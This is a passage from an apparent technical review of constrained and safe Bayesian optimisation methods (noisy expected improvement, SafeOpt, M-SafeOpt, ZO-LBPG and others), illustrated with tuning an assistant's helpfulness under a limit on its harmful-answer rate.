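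This version assumes exact measurements. With noise, the company doesn't know the true helpfulness of any configuration it has tried, or which of them were feasible, so it can't compute $f^*$. If it treats the measurements as exact, it can end up comparing candidates with a configuration that is actually infeasible. Suppose three of the six starting configurations have a true harmful-answer rate of 6%. Each has a 23.5% chance of measuring 5% or less, so the chance that at least one appears feasible is about 55%. Suppose one does, and its helpfulness is 80, while the best truly feasible trial has 72. A candidate with a predicted helpfulness of 75 and a standard deviation of 2 should have an expected improvement of 3.1 points, but when compared with 80 its expected improvement is only 0.004. The optimiser will then mostly ignore the region where the company could still make progress.

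### Requiring a probability

Gelbart and colleagues replace the constraint with one that the model can check:

$$\max_x \mathrm{E}[f(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(g(x)\ge 0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A configuration with a predicted safety value of 0.01 (one percentage point inside the limit) and a standard deviation of 0.01 is feasible with probability $\Phi(1) = 0.84$, which fails a requirement of 0.95. To pass, the predicted value has to be at least 1.64 standard deviations above zero. The company could find a configuration with the same standard deviation and a predicted harmful-answer rate of about 3.4%, or it could reduce this configuration's standard deviation to about 0.6 percentage points. If sampling error is the main source of uncertainty, that reduction takes about 2.7 times as many prompts.

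Each constraint has its own $\delta$. If an assistant meets each of three independent constraints with probability 95%, it meets all three with probability 86%, so a company that wants 95% overall has to require more than 95% for each constraint.

Gelbart and colleagues replace the unknown $f^*$ with the highest predicted objective among configurations that meet the probability requirement. If no configuration meets it, they drop the objective and test whichever configuration is most likely to be feasible. This is not too greedy, because a configuration is in truth either feasible or not. Repeated tests will therefore either confirm that the chosen configuration is feasible or lower its probability until another is more likely.

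The requirement applies to the recommendation and to the value that candidates have to beat, but not to the trials themselves. A candidate with an expected improvement of 10 points and a 30% chance of being feasible scores 3.0 (10 × 0.30), so it beats one with an expected improvement of 2 points and a 95% chance, which scores 1.9 (2 × 0.95).

Gelbart and colleagues also allow the objective and the constraint to be tested separately. This would suit the assistant, since the company can grade helpfulness and harm on different prompts. However, scoring each test by its own expected improvement doesn't work. In an unexplored region, one test alone can't show that a configuration is both feasible and more helpful than the best found so far, so the optimiser never tests there. Gelbart and colleagues instead use the joint score above to pick the configuration. They then run whichever test should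 give the most information about where the best feasible configuration lies, relative to the resources it uses.

In one experiment, Gelbart and colleagues tuned a sampling algorithm to produce as many effectively independent samples as possible in a fixed time, subject to standard convergence checks. After 50 iterations, the tuned version gave about 97,000 effective samples, against 1,100 for typical settings. They also compared their method with ordinary Bayesian optimisation that records a violation as a very bad objective value. Their method did better on both a topic model and a neural network, over five runs each. They attribute this to the sudden drops the penalty creates, which a Gaussian process fits poorly.

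### Averaging over the possible truths

The choice of bar still matters a lot in this approach. Letham and colleagues avoid choosing one. They start by defining what a search is worth after $n$ trials: the true objective value of the best feasible configuration tried, or $-M$ if none of them was feasible, where $M$ is a large penalty. Untried configurations count for nothing, because a team would not normally launch something it had never tested. If the true values were known, the improvement from a new trial would be

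$$I(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \text{ infeasible},\\ f(x)+M & x \text{ feasible, no earlier trial feasible},\\ \max(0, f(x)-f^*) & x \text{ feasible, some earlier trial feasible}.\end{cases}$$

The middle case covers the situation where Gelbart and colleagues ignore the objective. The two methods agree when $M$ is very large, but with a moderate $M$ the optimiser chooses the more helpful of two configurations that are equally likely to be feasible.

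The true values are not known, but the Gaussian processes give a joint probability distribution for them. Noisy expected improvement, as Letham and colleagues call their acquisition function, averages over that distribution:

1. Fit the Gaussian processes to the noisy readings.
2. Draw one plausible set of true values of $f$ and $g$ for all the configurations tried so far.
3. Treat the drawn values as exact. This settles which trials were feasible and which of them was the best.
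4. Refit the models to the drawn values without noise, and compute the expectation of $I(x)$ for each candidate.
5. Repeat for many draws and average the scores.

Suppose the company has tried two configurations. A has a helpfulness of 76 and an 84% chance of being feasible, while B has a helpfulness of 70 and is almost certainly feasible. For simplicity, we treat both helpfulness values as exact. Candidate C has a predicted helpfulness of 75, with a standard deviation of 2, and a 90% chance of being feasible. It is far enough from A and B that their draws don't affect it.

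| Rule for the bar | Bar | Score of C | Score of testing A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trial with a predicted safety value of at least zero | 76 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Best trial that is feasible with probability 95% | 70 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noisy expected improvement | 76 in 84% of draws, 70 in the rest | 1.0 | 0 |

Under the 95% rule, A doesn't count towards the bar, so it appears to offer a six-point improvement and the optimiser tests it again. Letham and colleagues criticise this behaviour, noting that when noise is high, the optimiser may keep retesting a few promising configurations until their probability of being feasible passes the threshold. Noisy expected improvement never repeats a trial, because each draw already fixes A's value.

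Repeating trials isn't obviously a mistake, since a company that has to recommend a feasible configuration could well want more evidence about A. Letham and colleagues checked this on a test problem with six settings by comparing the configurations that each method would recommend. The first rule in the table also produced clumps of trials with uncertain feasibility. By the end, both this rule and noisy expected improvement identified feasible configurations, but those from noisy expected improvement had clearly better objective values.

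Averaging takes a little more computation than a formula. Letham and colleagues used quasi-random draws, which cover the distribution more evenly than ordinary random ones. With 16 of these, they located the best candidate as accurately as with 50 random draws, and choosing the next trial took about ten seconds.

### Benchmarks and field experiments

Letham and colleagues compared four methods on four artificial problems with two to six settings and one or two constraints. They ran each search for 50 trials in batches of five and repeated it 100 times with fresh noise. Noisy expected improvement found the best feasible values on three problems and tied for best on the other with a method that picks trials for what they reveal about the location of the optimum. On the three problems without a tie, that method did worse than the first rule in the table. The first rule is identical to noisy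 expected improvement when there is no noise, and both used the same models, so the gap between them comes entirely from how they treat noise.

The fourth method, from the software package Spearmint, uses a trial as the result to beat only if its probability of being feasible is at least 0.99. In many rounds no trial qualified, so the method ignored the objective and searched only for feasible trials. A company that sets a strict requirement with 400 prompts a round could have the same problem. Letham and colleagues also gave every method the true noise variance, whereas the company has to estimate it from small counts of harmful answers.

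"Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments" reports two experiments on real systems at Facebook. The first tuned six settings of the component that selects content for a ranking model, with a lower limit on a second metric. It tested 31 configurations spread evenly over the space, then three that noisy expected improvement proposed. One of the three was feasible according to the model and had a significantly better objective value than the existing settings and all of the first 31. These were live tests, and the first 31 configurations were chosen without regard to the limit, which may be acceptable when the limit is on content quality but would be hard to justify when it is on harmful answers.

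The second experiment tuned seven settings of the compiler that runs Facebook's web code, to reduce processor time without increasing peak memory. It ran 30 evenly spread trials and then 70 proposed ones on machines that replayed user traffic. The best configuration came from trial 83, and the new settings went into the public version of the compiler. The median probability of being feasible rose from 0.77 in the evenly spread trials to 0.89 in the proposed ones. If all 70 proposed trials had a probability of 0.89, about eight of them would have exceeded the memory limit. Neither experiment included a rival method, so the evidence that noisy expected improvement beats the alternatives comes from the artificial problems.

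The method never repeats a trial. In a continuous space, it can still reduce uncertainty about a good configuration by testing its neighbours, but it is unsuitable for purely discrete choices, such as Abdulkadir's 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter modes for the assistant.

The other limitation is the assumption that errors about $f$ and $g$ are independent. In the ranking experiment, the objective and the constraint metric had a correlation of $-0.78$, and helpfulness and safety may well trade off in the same way. If a candidate's prediction errors are correlated to that degree, and its predicted values lie exactly at the bar and at the safety limit, the product of expected improvement and probability of feasibility overstates the true expectation by a factor of $1/(1-0.78)$, or about 4.5. This happens because the outcomes in which the candidate is very helpful are mostly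 those in which it is infeasible. Letham and colleagues call the extension to correlated objectives and constraints an open challenge.

### Paying for information

Expected improvement assigns no value to an infeasible trial, even one that would show exactly where the limit lies. The knowledge gradient, an older acquisition function for problems without constraints, scores a trial by how much it should improve the final recommendation, which is the configuration with the best predicted value, whether or not it has been tested. The optimiser therefore doesn't need to know which past trial was best, so noise causes less trouble.

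Chen, Liu and Tang (2021), in *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, add constraints. Let $v_n$ be the highest predicted objective among configurations with a predicted safety value of at least zero, after $n$ trials. For a single new trial at $x$, their score is

$$\exp\big(\mathrm{E}[v_{n+1}-v_n]\big)\,\Pr(z \ge 0),$$

where $z$ is the safety reading that the trial will produce. The exponential keeps the first factor positive, since a new reading can also reveal that the current recommendation is infeasible and so lower $v$.

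This has some odd consequences. A predicted safety value of zero means a 50% chance of feasibility, which is far below what a company would accept in a final choice. The exponential also makes the ranking of candidates depend on the units. An expected gain of two points on a 100-point scale multiplies the score by 7.4, while the same gain on a scale from 0 to 1 multiplies it by only 1.02, so the probability largely determines the ranking. The second factor again penalises trials that are likely to be infeasible, so they lose some of the credit for the information they provide, and that credit is what makes the knowledge gradient attractive.

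A more direct way to learn the constraint is to choose some trials for that purpose. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2023) does this with an algorithm called COBALT. It uses confidence bounds on $g$ to sort configurations into three groups: those whose lower bound is above zero (feasible with high confidence), those whose upper bound is below zero (infeasible with high confidence), and the rest, which are undecided. It discards the infeasible group. It also discards any configuration whose upper bound on $f$ is below the highest lower bound on $f$ in the feasible group, since such a configuration can't be the best.

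COBALT then chooses between two trials. The first would test the undecided configuration with the widest confidence interval for $g$. The second would test the remaining configuration whose upper bound on $f$ exceeds the best proven value by the most. COBALT compares the width of the first configuration's interval with the second's possible gain, and runs the trial with the larger number. If the safety interval is five points wide and the possible gain in helpfulness is three points, it runs the first trial. Here too, the choice depends on how the user scales $f$ and $g$.

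In return for this extra effort, Zhang, Zhu and Chen can prove a bound. They assume that the true functions are random draws from the Gaussian processes in the model, that the best feasible configuration satisfies each constraint with some margin, and that the confidence intervals never widen. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence interval for the best feasible objective value then contains the true value and is at most $\epsilon$ wide after

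$$T \ge \frac{C_1\,\beta_T\,\hat\gamma_T}{\epsilon^2}$$

rounds. Here $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence bounds, $\hat\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ rounds of readings can reveal about all the functions together, and $C_1$ depends on the noise. The width $\epsilon$ can't exceed the margin, so the proof needs many more rounds when the best configuration lies close to the limit. Cutting the margin to a quarter requires at least 16 times as many.

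The bound is also too loose to help with a small budget. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 3 points and the measurement error is 1 point for both helpfulness and safety, and the company wants an interval 1 point wide for each. With $\delta = 0.05$, even the smallest possible values of $\beta_T$ and $\hat\gamma_T$ give a bound of more than 600 rounds, but the company has only 30. The theorem also doesn't limit violations during the search, a problem that a separate line of work addresses. COBALT deliberately tests undecided configurations, so some violations are likely.

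Zhang, Zhu and Chen compared COBALT with three other methods, including constrained expected improvement, on six tasks in which between 0.38% and 78% of the search space was feasible. On two tasks, COBALT started more slowly but did best after the other methods got stuck at local optima. In a further test with one setting and noisy readings, only COBALT reliably found the best configuration within 2,000 trials, which was enough to test each of the 1,000 points in the search space twice. For an assistant with 30 rounds, the slow start may matter more than the later advantage.

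### Fairness limits on classifiers

In an early application to trained models, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (*Fair Bayesian Optimization*, 2021) tuned the training settings of classifiers for accuracy, subject to a limit on unfairness. In the main experiments, they measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction, and set the limit at 0.05. Their method, FairBO, uses constrained expected improvement. Until it finds a configuration that meets the limit, it tests the configuration most likely to do so.

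FairBO was tested on data about income, credit risk and reoffending. On the income data, it found a good, fair random forest five times faster than random search did. In an example run, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying accurate but unfair models and never found one within the fairness limit. Two methods that treated fairness as a second objective found a better overall range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but ran too few trials that met the limit. These results support using a constraint when the acceptable level of unfairness is fixed in advance, for example by law.

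Tuning alone also came close to methods that build fairness into training. With a limit of 0.1, linear models tuned by FairBO had validation errors of 17.5%, 19.6% and 30.7% on the three data sets, compared with 16.4%, 18.5% and 28.5% for the best specialised method. The settings that most affected fairness were mainly those that prevent overfitting, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest. Perrone and colleagues suggest that a more restricted model is less able to distinguish between the groups.

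FairBO returns the most accurate model whose measured unfairness on the validation data is within the limit, with no margin for error. The credit data set has only 1,000 records, and 300 of them were used for validation. If those were 100 women and 200 men, and 75% of each group received a positive prediction, the measured difference between the groups' positive prediction rates would have a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. That is larger than the limit of 5 points, so the reported results are better evidence that FairBO searches efficiently than that the chosen models are fair to new people.

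*A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) still uses the standard form of constrained expected improvement, for problems where the user can also run tests that need fewer resources but are less accurate. Its definition of $f^*$ requires at least one feasible observation, so when the readings are noisy, the optimiser must still determine which trials were feasible.

### What a probability of feasibility is worth

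All these methods rely on the model's probability that a configuration is feasible, which can change a great deal with the model's assumptions. In the earlier example, one configuration of the assistant was tested once and gave 12 harmful answers in 400, and a nearby configuration was untested. With a prior correlation of 0.8 between their safety values, the untested configuration was feasible with probability 77%. That probability would be 96% with a correlation of 0.99, enough to pass a 95% requirement, and 63% with a correlation of 0.5. The company can't determine from one trial which correlation is right. The prior mean matters just as much far from the data. If the company had guessed that a typical configuration is 3 points inside the limit, instead of right at it, the distant configuration would be feasible with probability 84% instead of 50%.

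More trials help to estimate these quantities. Gelbart and colleagues average over many plausible lengthscales instead of fixing one, which protects against a bad estimate, but every model in the average still has the same type of kernel. If harm rises abruptly when the filter threshold passes some value, a smooth kernel may give unsafe configurations a high probability of being safe. *Bayesian Optimisation under State-Preservation Constraints* (2026) similarly reports that when the feasible region is thin and extends much further in some directions than in others, a few resource-intensive tests are not enough to locate its boundary, and the constraint model is often poor.

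If the model is right, 95% of the recommendations it rates at 95% would be feasible across many searches, even though the optimiser picked each one from many candidates. But the company has one assistant and can't easily verify the model from 30 trials. Testing the final configuration on fresh prompts gives evidence that doesn't depend on the kernel.

Even with a perfect model, an optimiser that multiplies expected improvement by the probability of being safe can choose unsafe trials, because a large enough expected gain will outweigh some risk. To guarantee that every trial is safe, the optimiser needs a rule that excludes every configuration outside a safe set, however promising it looks.

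## How can every trial be kept safe while the optimiser still explores?

A search can keep every trial feasible if it starts from a configuration known to be safe and moves away only as far as the evidence allows. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) built the SafeOpt algorithm on this idea in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation after spinal cord injury, where a bad setting is often painful.

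### The SafeOpt loop

SafeOpt uses the Gaussian process to put a lower and an upper confidence bound on the safety value of each configuration:

$$\underline{g}_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x), \qquad \overline{g}_t(x) = \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

The original algorithm has only one function, which serves as both the objective and the safety measure. With a separate objective $f$, which gets bounds of the same form, each round goes as follows:

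1. Update the bounds. If an earlier round gave a tighter bound, keep that one, so that the intervals never widen.
2. Extend the safe set, which at first contains only the starting configurations. A new configuration joins if it is close enough to a member that is well inside the limit.
3. Find the potential maximisers. These are the safe configurations whose upper bound on $f$ is at least as high as the highest lower bound on $f$ in the safe set.
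4. Find the potential expanders. These are the safe configurations where a good enough result would prove that some configuration outside the safe set is feasible.
5. Among the potential maximisers and expanders, test the configuration with the widest confidence interval.

Step 2 needs a Lipschitz constant for $g$, here called the slope limit $L_x$. A configuration $x'$ joins the safe set if some member $x$ satisfies

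$$\underline{g}_t(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') \ge 0,$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between them. Suppose the assistant's safety value at temperature 0.5 has a lower bound of 0.02, which means a harmful-answer rate of at most 3%, and the slope limit is 0.1 per unit of temperature. Over a distance of 0.2, the safety value can fall by at most 0.02, which leaves it at zero or above. With the filter unchanged, every temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 is therefore feasible, including those that nobody has tested.

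To see how the remaining steps choose a trial, take three temperatures from a safe set that runs from 0 to 0.7:

| Temperature | Bounds on safety value (points) | Bounds on helpfulness | Potential maximiser? | Potential expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 60 to 64 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 2.0 to 4.5 | 66 to 72 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | −1.5 to 4.8 | 62 to 80 | Yes | Yes |

Temperature 0.3 can't be the best, because its helpfulness is at most 64 and the helpfulness at 0.5 is at least 66. It can't expand the safe set either, because even a safety value of 4.0 points would only prove temperatures up to 0.7 feasible. At 0.7, a safety value of 4.8 points would extend the safe set to 1.18. Both intervals at 0.7 are also the widest in the table, so SafeOpt tests it next. The result at 0.5 already rules out a safety value below zero at 0.7, even though 0.7's own lower bound is negative.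 If the trial raises that lower bound to 1.5 points, the safe set grows to 0.85.

Without the expanders, the search can stall before it finds the best configuration it could safely reach. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the safe configuration with the highest upper bound on the objective, using 100 random functions with 100 safe starting points each. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average, because the simpler rule sometimes skipped unpromising configurations at the edge of the safe set and so never found what lay beyond them.

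### How wide the bounds must be

The guarantee depends on the multiplier $\beta_t$. According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms most often use a formula from 2017:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}.$$

It applies when the safety value is in units that make the model's noise variance $s^2$ equal to one. Each quantity in it pays for a different source of error:

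- $B$ is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of $g$. It covers the error that would remain with perfect measurements, since the model must still guess between tests and pulls its estimates towards the prior mean.
- $R$ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the measurement error, so noisier readings widen the bounds.
- $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of $\tfrac12\ln\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}/s^2)$ over all possible choices of $t-1$ trials. It is larger when the kernel lets many regions vary independently, because noise can then mislead the model in more places.
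- $\ln(1/\delta)$ pays for the confidence level.

(The 1 is a by-product of the proof.) With the earlier prior for the assistant, which has a standard deviation of 3 points, a measurement error of 1 point, $B=2$, $R=1$ and $\delta=5\%$, $\beta$ is 4.8 in the first round. By comparison, 1.64 standard deviations gave a single configuration a 95% probability of feasibility under the model. Increasing the confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises $\beta$ only to 6.0. The formula that Sui and colleagues originally used would give about 96 for the same example.

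Even the newer formula requires a lot of evidence. Suppose the company repeatedly tests one configuration on fresh prompts and finds an average harmful-answer rate of 1%, a safety value of 4 points. Fiedler and colleagues give a version of the formula that replaces $\gamma$ with the information from the trials actually run. With $R=1$, the typical standard deviation of the readings near the limit, this version takes eight trials to raise the lower bound to 2 points. With $R=2.5$, which covers every rate, it takes 28 trials, nearly the whole budget of 30. Many implementations fix $\beta$ at 2 or 3, which voids the guarantee.

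Setting $B=2$ is also less cautious than it may look. A function with norm $B$ can't exceed $B$ times the prior standard deviation in magnitude, so here the safety value always lies within 6 points of zero. The company would be assuming that no configuration has a harmful-answer rate above 11%. For the kernel introduced earlier, $B$ also implies a slope limit of $B\tau/\ell$, where $\tau$ is the prior standard deviation and $\ell$ the lengthscale. With a lengthscale of 0.6 for temperature, this limit is $2 \times 3/0.6 = 10$ points per unit, the 0.1 used above.

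### The safety theorem

The theorem relies on the standard conditions described earlier: a fixed safety value $g$; one or more starting configurations, all feasible; and sub-Gaussian measurement errors with a known $R$. The errors must also average zero regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, and the user must know both limits on irregularity, the norm bound $B$ and the slope limit $L_x$.

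With probability at least $1-\delta$, every configuration that SafeOpt tests then satisfies $g(x_t)\ge 0$. This is the every-trial guarantee. (Sui and colleagues assumed bounded noise, but the newer $\beta$ extends the result to sub-Gaussian noise.)

The proof begins with the confidence bounds. With a prior mean of zero, the predicted safety value is a weighted sum of the readings. Let $\mathbf{w}(x)$ be the weights, $\mathbf{g}$ the true safety values at the tested configurations and $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ the measurement errors. The prediction error is then

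$$\mu(x)-g(x) = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}-g(x)}_{\text{error without noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}(x)^\top\boldsymbol{\eta}}_{\text{effect of noise}}.$$

The norm bound limits the noise-free part of the error to $B\,\sigma(x)$. This step requires a fixed function, because $\mathbf{g}$ combines values from different rounds as values of one function. The noise term is harder to bound because the optimiser uses earlier readings to choose each trial, so its choices depend on the errors in those readings. The proof therefore uses a martingale inequality, which allows for this dependence. It shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the noise term stays below $(\beta_t - B)\,\sigma(x)$ for all configurations and all rounds at once.

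Now suppose the bounds hold. A configuration $x'$ in the safe set is either a starting configuration, which is feasible by assumption, or joined because of some earlier member $x$. In the latter case,

$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; \underline{g}_t(x) - L_x\,d(x,x') \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first inequality is the slope limit, the second is the confidence bound, and the third is the condition for joining the safe set. SafeOpt tests only members of this set, so every trial is feasible. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the whole search, so the company doesn't have to multiply it by the number of rounds. But if the bounds are wrong at one configuration, SafeOpt may add several infeasible neighbours to the safe set because of that error, so failures may occur in clusters.

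Sui and colleagues also prove that SafeOpt eventually finds a good configuration. While the safe set stays the same, repeated tests narrow the intervals of the potential expanders. Once these intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$, either the safe set grows or it already contains every configuration that measurements of that accuracy can prove feasible. The intervals of the potential maximisers also narrow until the recommendation is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

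The number of rounds in this second result grows with the number of reachable configurations and with $1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 reachable configurations, an accuracy of one point and the prior and noise in the example, the bound exceeds 80,000 rounds, even with the newer $\beta$. The safety guarantee holds from the first round, but the theory does not ensure that 30 rounds will find anything better than the starting configuration.

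### The best reachable configuration

The word "best" above refers only to configurations that SafeOpt can reach from its starting point. If measurements reveal the safety value to within $\epsilon$, one step of expansion turns a safe set $S$ into

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{x' : g(x)-\epsilon-L_x\,d(x,x')\ge 0 \text{ for some } x \in S\}.$$

Repeating the step until it adds no new configurations gives the reachable set. Suppose the assistant is feasible at temperatures up to 0.8, infeasible from 0.8 to 1.1, and feasible again from 1.1 to 1.3. A search that starts at 0.5 never gets past the infeasible gap, even if the most helpful configuration is at 1.2.

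Any other method with the same information would have the same restriction, because the readings from the reachable set are compatible with both a function that is feasible at 1.2 and one that isn't. A method that tested 1.2 would break the safety limit in the second case, so it couldn't guarantee safety. The company can get past a gap only with outside knowledge, such as a second starting configuration on the far side.

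The search can also stop short when there is no gap. SafeOpt's theory assumes a finite list of configurations, so the company might consider temperatures at intervals of 0.1. With a slope limit of 10 points per unit and an accuracy of 0.5 points, SafeOpt can move to the next temperature only from a configuration with a safety value of at least 1.5 points, which means a harmful-answer rate of 3.5% or less. A finer grid reduces the required margin, and so does a lower slope limit if the company can justify one.

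Sui and colleagues tried SafeOpt on two real data sets. In one, the algorithm recommended films to a user and had to avoid any that the user would rate below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, an ordinary algorithm with no safety rule picked a film below the threshold on its fourth attempt, while SafeOpt's first four picks were all above it. The other data set recorded how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to 126 electrode configurations. The ordinary algorithm soon broke the limit on both data sets, while SafeOpt very rarely did. However, the simpler rule without expanders did almost as well as SafeOpt, so SafeOpt's advantage on the random functions may matter little in some applications.

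### What later versions change

Several later algorithms keep the safe set but remove restrictions or use the trials differently. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the slope limit. A configuration joins the safe set when its own lower bound is above the threshold. To find expanders, the algorithm adds a hypothetical reading at a configuration's upper bound to the model and checks whether any new configuration would join. The user no longer has to supply $L_x$, but safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process and $\beta$.

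A robot's controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to handle several safety constraints that are separate from the objective. The extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, models the objective and each constraint, and tests a configuration only if it satisfies all the constraints with high probability. The company could use it to limit both the overall harmful-answer rate and the rate of severe answers. The safe set would then grow only as fast as the constraint that is hardest to prove, probably the one on severe answers because they are so rare. SafeOpt-MC can also include conditions that the user observes but doesn't choose. In experiments on a quadrotor, it used what it had learned at one flying speed to tune the controller for another.

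SafeOpt mixes expansion and optimisation in every round. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe set and then searches for the best configuration inside it. StageOpt makes sense if the safe region is small at the start and the budget is large enough to map it. But with 30 rounds, the company might spend 20 finding out which temperatures are safe and discover in the last ten that the most helpful one was close to the starting temperature.

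Goal-directed methods are designed to avoid that waste. In GoOSE, an algorithm from 2019, an ordinary optimiser proposes a configuration that might be both feasible and good. If the proposal isn't yet in the safe set, GoOSE tests safe configurations that could help prove it feasible. It continues until the proposal joins the safe set or is found to be unreachable, and it doesn't explore the rest of the boundary.

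Another approach is to choose trials by the information they provide. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt expands the safe set in all directions, including those already known to be suboptimal. Its alternative, ITL, keeps one set of configurations that might be both feasible and optimal, and picks the safe trial that reveals most about them. To learn about an untested configuration, SafeOpt narrows the interval at a safe one and extrapolates with the slope limit, whereas ITL uses the correlation between the two in the Gaussian process. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also chooses trials by the information they provide, and works in a continuous space. Most earlier methods need a grid, which soon becomes too large as the number of settings grows.

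All these methods aim to find a good configuration by the end, and many of their trials may be safe but unhelpful. This matters if the trials serve real users. The usual measure of the loss is cumulative regret,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*)-f(x_t)\big),$$

where $x^*$ is the best feasible configuration. If this sum grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round falls towards zero. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, achieve this with an algorithm called M-SafeOpt. It needs one setting that always makes the system less safe as it increases, such as the dose of a drug, and the lowest value of that setting must be safe whatever the other settings are.

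The assistant's filter is such a setting. Relaxing it turns some refusals back into answers and changes nothing else, so the harmful-answer rate can only stay the same or rise. A filter that refuses everything is safe at any temperature, so M-SafeOpt can start from the strictest filter at every temperature and relax it gradually. This lets it reach safe temperatures on both sides of a gap.

M-SafeOpt also discards temperatures that can't contain the best safe setting. Suppose that, at one temperature, the most relaxed filter setting proven safe is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmful-answer rate there is at least 3%, and helpfulness is at most 70. If the rate rises by at least 10 percentage points per unit of relaxation, it reaches the 5% limit by 0.6. If helpfulness rises by at most 20 points per unit, it can't exceed 74 by that setting. The algorithm therefore drops this temperature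 if another has a proven helpfulness of 75 and no setting already proven safe at this one can match it.

For the assistant, the required minimum rate of increase is the assumption most likely to fail. If the filter's predicted probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold through the middle changes almost nothing, so the rate of increase there is close to zero. M-SafeOpt then has no basis for estimating how far the safe range could extend. The company could respace the filter scale so that each step lets through about the same number of extra answers, but it would still have to assume that some of those answers are harmful.

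### A safe search over a language model's parameters

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same requirement to language models by requiring every version of the model that produces answers during training to be feasible. Their method, ZO-LBPG, moves through the parameter space in small steps from a safe start. It is a zeroth-order method, meaning it estimates gradients by changing the parameters slightly and comparing the resulting answers. It is not Bayesian optimisation, and has no Gaussian process or map of safe configurations.

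ZO-LBPG maximises the objective plus a log-barrier term,

$$f(x) + \kappa\ln g(x),$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive weight. The gradient of the barrier is $\kappa\nabla g(x)/g(x)$, so halving the distance to the limit doubles the push away from it. In each iteration, ZO-LBPG estimates the safety value from yes-or-no judgements and replaces it with a lower confidence bound, which strengthens the push. It then limits the step so that a single update can use up at most half of the safety value. The trial versions that it needs for the gradient also have to stay inside the limit.

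Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. They froze the model and trained an adapter, a small addition to some of its layers, with only eight adjustable parameters. Two other models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness on scales from 0 to 5, and the average harmlessness score had to be at least 2.25. The training methods received only noisy simulated judgements, whose probabilities depended on these scores, with 256 judgements for each question about an answer or a pair of answers.

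The comparison was with a primal-dual method, which subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts its weight as it goes. The weight rises after violations and falls when the model is safe, so the search tends to swing back and forth across the limit. After 300 iterations with each of three random seeds, the results were:

| Method | Infeasible iterates | Lowest estimated safety value | Final helpfulness |
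|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint (one seed) | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

With the primal-dual method, 31.3% of iterates (the versions of the model at each iteration) were infeasible by more than two standard errors, so measurement noise doesn't explain most of the violations. The method's theory guarantees feasibility only on average. In a smaller artificial problem, a less noisy gradient estimate reduced the share of infeasible iterates only from 66.6% to 64.1%.

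Staying safe reduced the gain in helpfulness, but not by much. The model started at a helpfulness of 2.39, and the feasible iterates of the primal-dual method averaged 2.86. ZO-LBPG achieved about three quarters of that improvement. It settled at a safety value of about 0.17, roughly one confidence width from the limit, which suggests that better safety measurements would have let it move closer to the limit.

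However, the theorem behind ZO-LBPG doesn't cover this run, because the confidence widths came from the observed scatter of the judgements and the limit on curvature was set at five times the largest value measured in the model. The allowed failure probability was also 10% per iteration. The theorem adds these probabilities over the search, so it guarantees nothing for 300 iterations. The lowest safety value of +0.025 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. The constraint also applied to an average score, not to the chance of a harmful answer.

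ZO-LBPG also needs far more feedback than the company's 12,000 graded answers. Each iteration used about 524,000 simulated judgements, or more than 150 million in a run, to tune eight parameters.

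## Do these guarantees hold in practice when the system stays fixed?

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they know of replaces the formula for $\beta_t$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, and so loses the guarantee. They ran simulations to see how often this leads to unsafe trials when the true function never changes.

### What the rule of thumb does

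SafeOpt needs bounds that hold for all configurations in all rounds. A value of 2 gives about 95% coverage for a single configuration in a single round, because a normally distributed variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. The true function may also be rougher than the model predicts.

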